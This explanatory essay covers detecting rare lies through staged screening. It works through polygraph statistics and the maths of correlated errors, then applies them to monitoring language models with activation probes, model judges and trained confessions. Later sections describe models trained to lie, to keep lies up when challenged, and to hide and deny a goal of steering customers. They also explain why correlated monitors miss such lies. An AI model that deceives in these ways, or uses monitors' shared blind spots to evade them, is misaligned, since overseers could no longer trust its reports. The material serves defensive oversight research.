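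Survey researchers can ask about real behaviour using randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. People may refuse to answer an embarrassing question or lie. Warner argued in *Randomized Response* that letting chance disguise each answer could remove the reason to do either.

The encyclopedia entry *Randomized response* gives an example about marijuana. Each respondent secretly throws a die. Anyone who throws a six responds to "I have consumed marijuana", and everyone else responds to "I have never consumed marijuana". The interviewer hears only yes or no. A user says yes one time in six and a non-user five times in six, so these are the sensitivity and the false positive rate. If 75 of 100 people say yes, the share of users is

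(75 − 83.3) ÷ (16.7 − 83.3) = 12.5%

Here the sensitivity is lower than the false positive rate, but the formula still works. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a doping survey that used the birthday of each respondent's mother instead of a die. Respondents whose mothers were born between January and April had to say yes whatever the truth was.

Randomising the answers makes the estimate less precise. In the marijuana example, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 if everyone answered a direct question honestly, so randomised response needs nearly four times as many people for the same precision. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* compares the two designs when some people lie in answer to a direct question. If half of the marijuana users denied using it, the estimate from a direct survey would be about 6% however many people took part, and randomised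 response would have the smaller average squared error with more than about 90 respondents.

An agency could use this method to estimate how many employees have broken a common security rule, without putting anyone under suspicion. It would be impractical for estimating how many are spies. With a base rate of one in 1,000, the die version would need about five million respondents for a margin of ±0.05 percentage points, and it would work only if the spies followed the instructions.

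## Screening in two stages, and what correlated errors do to it

When most flags are wrong, the obvious remedy is to test the flagged cases again. In serial testing, the first test uses few resources and screens every case. The second test is usually better but uses more resources, and it checks only the cases the first one flagged. A case counts as a lie only if both tests flag it. In parallel testing, both tests screen every case, and a case counts as a lie if either test flags it.

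Suppose a million statements include 1,000 lies, and two tests each catch 80% of lies and flag 5% of truths. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when one test misjudges a truth or a lie, the other is no more likely to misjudge it too.

| Rule | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Both must flag (serial) | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |
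| Either may flag (parallel) | 960 | 97,403 | 1.0% |

Each flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 80 ÷ 5, or 16. One flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 16:999, and two raise them to 256:999, a probability of 20%. The second test also adds little work, because it covers only 50,750 of the million statements.

The disadvantage is that sensitivity falls to 64%. The 200 lies that the first test misses never reach the second, so the first threshold should usually be lenient. If the first test caught 95% of lies and flagged 20% of truths, the pair would catch 760 lies instead of 640. But the second test would examine four times as many statements, and only 7% of the final flags would be correct. Parallel testing suits someone who must not miss a lie and doesn't mind false alarms, which rarely describes a screener looking for rare lies.

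### The polygraph's missing second test

The National Research Council considers polygraph screening closer to serial testing, because agencies don't normally investigate people who pass. It compares this with medicine, where a biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer after a positive mammogram or blood test for prostate cancer.

A detailed investigation could serve the same purpose as the biopsy, but in the spy example the suspicious threshold would require 1,606 investigations, and eight of the ten spies would pass under the friendly one. The committee thought another independent test could help, either before the polygraph or between the polygraph and the investigation. If a test before the polygraph removed 90% of loyal employees and one spy in ten from the pool, about 22 loyal employees would fail the polygraph for each spy caught, instead of 200.

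The committee knew of no more accurate test for the second stage, but the second test doesn't have to be more accurate than the first. An equally accurate, independent test would cut the number of loyal employees who fail from 1,598 to about 256 and still catch six of the ten spies.

Nobody had shown that such independent evidence was available. The National Research Council found no study that measured how much the polygraph adds to background checks and interviews. It also found no agency with a written standard for combining polygraph results with other information. When the committee asked the Energy Department for its manual on the subject, officials first said it was privileged and later said it was unfinished.

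### The correlation formula

Errors are rarely independent. Anxiety may cause an honest employee to fail two polygraph tests, and two monitors may both flag a piece of code that is unusual but legitimate.

To see how much this matters, take only the honest cases and record a 1 for each case a test flags and a 0 for each it passes. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two false positive rates. The covariance between the two sets of numbers is the share of honest cases that both tests flag, minus f₁ × f₂, the share we would expect from independent tests. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √[f₁(1 − f₁)] and √[f₂(1 − f₂)]. Rearranging gives

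share of truths that both tests flag = f₁f₂ + ρ × √[f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)]

The same formula works for lies, with the sensitivities in place of the false positive rates. If ρ is 0.3 in both groups, the pair flags

- 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.7% of truths, up from 0.25%
- 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 69% of lies, up from 64%

The table applies this to the million statements.

| Correlation | Lies both tests flag | Truths both tests flag | Correct flags |
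|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 656 | 7,243 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 688 | 16,733 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 720 | 26,224 | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 784 | 45,205 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the benefit of the second test. The honest cases that reach it are those the first test wrongly flagged, and it flags f + ρ(1 − f) of them, or about a third, instead of one in 20. A second flag therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by only 2.6, whereas an independent one would multiply them by 16.

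Repeating the same test is nearly useless, as the bottom rows show. If the second run always gives the same result as the first, it adds nothing. If the two runs correlate at 0.9, the share of flags that are correct rises only from 1.58% to 1.70%. An agency that repeats the same polygraph test, or an operator who asks the same model judge the same question twice, probably gets results close to those in these rows.

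Nearly all the harm comes from correlation among the truths. With a correlation of 0.3 among truths and none among lies, 3.7% of flags would be correct. If the correlation were 0.3 among lies and zero among truths, 22% would be correct, slightly more than with fully independent tests. In parallel testing, the harm comes from correlation among the lies, which reduces the number caught from 960 to 912.

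A single correlation can also hide false alarms that more tests won't remove. We would get the same correlation of 0.3 among honest statements if about 1.6% of them always set off both tests and the tests erred independently on the rest. If a third, fourth and fifth test also always flagged those statements, roughly 15,500 false alarms would remain after all five. Even if the five tests together caught every lie, at most 6% of the final flags would be correct.

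### Successive hurdles

Polygraph examiners use a form of serial testing called "successive hurdles". Krapohl and Stern (2003), in *Principles of Multiple-Issue Polygraph Screening*, recommend a broad first test that is sensitive to deception, even though some truthful people will fail it. Anyone who passes is finished, and everyone else discusses the result with the examiner and takes a second test with narrower questions. They prefer a different technique for the second test, to avoid carrying the same errors from one stage to the next. Handler, Nelson and Blalock (2008), in *A Focused Polygraph Technique for PCSOT and Law Enforcement Screening Programs*, connect the approach with Meehl and Rosen's 1955 paper on base rates.

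The principle is sound, but two polygraph techniques may be too similar for their errors to be independent. Both record the breathing, sweating and pulse of the same person, who may be equally frightened both times and knows by the second test that the first went badly. The National Research Council stated that combined tests need independent sources of information, and that the simulation studies of polygraph screening had rarely met this condition.

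Handler and colleagues, who favour polygraph screening, acknowledge that a person may lie in answer to one question and react more strongly to another. If the second test then covers only the question with the strongest reaction, a spy who lied in answer to a different one might pass by telling the truth.

In the same issue of the journal *Polygraph*, Senter and Dollins tested a second stage that used a different scoring rule but no new evidence. Three scorers each assessed charts from 200 people in real cases with confirmed outcomes, which gave 600 decisions. Under the first rule, a person fails with a total score of −6 or lower, passes with +6 or higher, and otherwise gets no opinion. The second rule also fails anyone who scores −3 or lower on a single question. Senter and Dollins applied it to the cases that the first rule left open.

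| | First rule alone | First rule, then second |
|---|---|---|
| Liars who fail | 71.0% | 84.9% |
| Truthful people who fail | 5.5% | 19.2% |
| Truthful people who pass | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Correct among definite results | 91.6% | 86.4% |

Senter and Dollins concluded that one-stage and two-stage scoring are about equally accurate, and that two-stage scoring is more useful because it settles more cases. But it would be much worse for screening. With one liar in 1,000, switching from one-stage to two-stage scoring would raise the number of honest people who fail for each liar caught from 77 to 226.

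The second rule's conditions for passing are stricter than the first rule's, so it never cleared anyone. It could only turn an undecided case into a failure, which made the procedure equivalent to parallel testing in two steps. Among the undecided cases, it failed 63% of the liars and 50% of the truthful people. A failure at this stage therefore multiplied the odds of lying by only about 1.3, because the first rule had already used most of the information in the charts.

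### Reviewers who rarely see a lie

In many systems the last stage is a person who reads whatever the software has flagged. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target missed it more often when targets were rare. If the same is true of lies, a reviewer will miss a larger share of them when few of the flagged items are lies.

An extra automated stage could then increase the number of lies caught, even though it discards some. In the first example, about one in 63 cases flagged by one test is a lie, compared with one in five flagged by two independent tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer recognises 70% of the lies in the first queue and 95% in the second. The reviewer would catch 560 of the 800 lies in the first queue and 608 of the 640 in the second. The second test discards 160 lies, but the whole system still catches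 48 more, and the reviewer reads about 3,100 cases instead of 50,750.

Reviewers' errors can also become correlated with each other or with errors from earlier stages. The National Research Council notes that averaging the verdicts of several polygraph examiners who score a chart separately can improve accuracy, because their individual quirks tend to cancel. If each examiner sees the previous verdicts first, they will agree more often, but the final decision will probably be less accurate. For the same reason, a reviewer who sees a monitor's score before reading a transcript is a less independent check on the monitor.

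### A cheap probe followed by a model judge

For language models, the natural first test is a probe. It reads activations the model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that their probe needed about a millionth of the computing power of a language model doing the same job. They used it to find conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, but the same design could work for lies.

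McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations GPT-4o had written, and tested them on six other datasets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They thought neither was good enough to use alone if false positives directly affected users. But they thought a probe with a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could still be a useful first filter, because a false alarm at that stage only leads to some extra computing.

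In their two-stage system, a language model read the cases about which the probe was least certain, and the final score was the average of the probe's score and the model's. Sending 40% of cases to one fine-tuned model worked as well as running that model on all of them. Adding a language model weaker than the probe also improved the results, which suggests that the two made somewhat different errors. The combination never beat the strongest language model alone, but it came close with much less computation.

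The bell-curve model shows how correlation could produce that result. The two detectors' rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.15 for the probe and 2.45 for the language model. If their scores have a correlation r within each class, the best weighted combination has

combined d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)]

where d₁ and d₂ are the separate values. At a false positive rate of 1%, the combination would catch 83% of high-stakes cases if r were 0, 64% if r were 0.5 and 56% if r were 0.8. The last figure is barely above the 55% for the language model alone. A high correlation is only one possible explanation, since a simple average may also be a poor way to combine the scores.

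To look for rare lies, this system would need a different way of selecting cases for the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues treated a case as uncertain if its score was close to the median. This makes sense when half the cases are positive, because the median then lies between the two groups. When only one case in 1,000 is positive, the median is the score of a typical negative case. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.91, the 10% of cases nearest the median would include fewer than 2% of the positives, which is worse than choosing at random. The 10% with the highest scores would include about 73%. McKenzie and colleagues found selecting the highest or lowest scores less consistent, but their test sets were balanced.

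### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using judges from different companies may not give an operator independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

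Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, judges will become more accurate individually but less useful for checking each other.

These agreement rates can't go straight into the correlation formula. A lie detector has only two possible verdicts, so two detectors that are both wrong about a case always agree. The formula requires the rate at which both detectors are wrong about the same case.

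Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with their own human ratings for 450 pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. On the bell-curve model, if two sets of scores correlate at 0.65 among honest cases and each threshold flags 5% of those cases, the flags correlate at about 0.31. That is almost the same correlation that cut the share of flags that were correct from 20% to 4%. The estimate is rough, because rating résumés is a different task from detecting lies. It may also be too high, because any mistake in the human ratings appears as the same error in every model.

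Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the choices had been independent. Some of those rejected everywhere were presumably weak candidates whom every model was right to reject, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap.

Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right on 70% of two-choice questions and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 95% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more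 than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. With independent errors, we would expect about three such questions even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time.

Shared errors are especially harmful when a model judges another model like itself. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the marking key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the judge's own were marked correct. Such a judge would also pass a lie that matched one of its own errors.

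Hollinsworth and colleagues examined a case like this. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and a judge with the same training would not flag them. They collected answers to 90 questions on these subjects and used an American model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the answers. For every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated the clearly false answers from the clearly true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A probe might therefore catch lies that a second language model would miss for the same reason the first did.

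### Asking the model to confess

The second test could also be to ask the model itself. In December 2025 OpenAI described training a model to report its own misbehaviour in a separate confession. Cooney and colleagues suggest teaching models to admit lies when asked, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour.

The value of a confession depends mostly on how often honest models confess falsely. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B did so 19% of the time and one Qwen model 0.6% of the time. Suppose that half of all lying models confess, and that 1.6% of the first test's flags are correct, as in the example at the start of this section. If the two tests' errors are independent, a confession raises the probability of a lie to about 4% for Llama and 56% for the Qwen model. The Qwen figure is uncertain because it is based on only one false confession in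 160 answers. The true rate of false confessions could be as high as 3%, in which case the probability of a lie would be about 21%.

A denial is much weaker evidence than a confession, because a model that lied to hide something has the same reason to lie about having lied. Half of the lie-inducing instructions in Cooney and colleagues' main test set told the model to keep up the lie when challenged. An operator who dropped every case in which the model denied lying would miss the most persistent lies. It is safer to move a case to the front of the reviewers' queue when the model confesses and to ignore a denial.

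The operator also has to ask in the right context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this aim. The model behaved normally with free users. When a business customer asked about the aim, a probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When a free user asked, it flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, may not believe it has the aim. If so, even a model trained to confess with perfect honesty would deny the aim to free users, the same context in which the probe fails.

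Confessions and probes may overlap in other ways. Several of the best probes read the activations while the model answers a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", so they depend on the same question as a confession does. The probe and the model's own yes-or-no probabilities had similar median AUROCs on the models with hidden goals, but similar AUROCs don't show whether the two fail on the same cases. An operator would need to know that before using one to check the other.

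### Measuring the correlation

To measure the correlation, a researcher runs both tests on the same labelled cases and counts the cases both flag, separately for honest statements and lies. Suppose each test flags 500 of 10,000 honest statements. Independent tests would have about 25 flagged statements in common. If these two tests have 168 in common, the correlation is (0.0168 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0475, or about 0.3.

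Calculating the correlation across truths and lies together can make independent errors look correlated. If half the statements are lies, two tests with 80% sensitivity, a 5% false positive rate and completely independent errors have an overall correlation of 0.58, because both tend to be right. The percentage of cases on which the tests agree is also a poor measure, because it changes little when errors are correlated. On honest statements, these tests would agree 90.5% of the time if their errors were independent and 93.4% of the time if the errors correlated at 0.3. That small difference corresponds to the fall from 20% to 4% in the share of flags that are correct.

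An operator who only wants to know how a serial system will perform can run the first test on a large set of honest cases, then run the second test on the ones it flagged. The share that the second test also flags is the second test's false positive rate in the serial system. In the example, this would be about 5% for independent tests and 33% for tests with a correlation of 0.3, so a few hundred flagged honest cases are enough to distinguish the two. The operator should use the thresholds intended for real use, because the correlation between the two sets of flags changes with the thresholds even if the correlation between the scores stays the same.

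The honest cases also need to be as difficult as those in real traffic, or the tests may raise too few false alarms to reveal a shared weakness.

Where no such measurement exists, the way the tests work gives some indication of whether they will fail together. They are likely to if they read the same evidence, as Senter and Dollins's scoring rules did, or if the same company built both models. They may also do so if they learned from similar examples. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to make models hide an assumption about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both performed near chance, while the did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Requiring the Apollo probe and the classifier to agree would have caught few of these lies, and adding the did-you-lie probe in parallel would have caught many more.

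A probe and a judge that reads the text are more likely to make different mistakes, but they can still share a weakness. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned "emergency exit doors", and a careless judge might make the same mistake. Records from outside the conversation are less prone to this problem. If an agent claims to have run a program's tests, the system's log shows whether it did, regardless of how suspicious the agent's wording looks.
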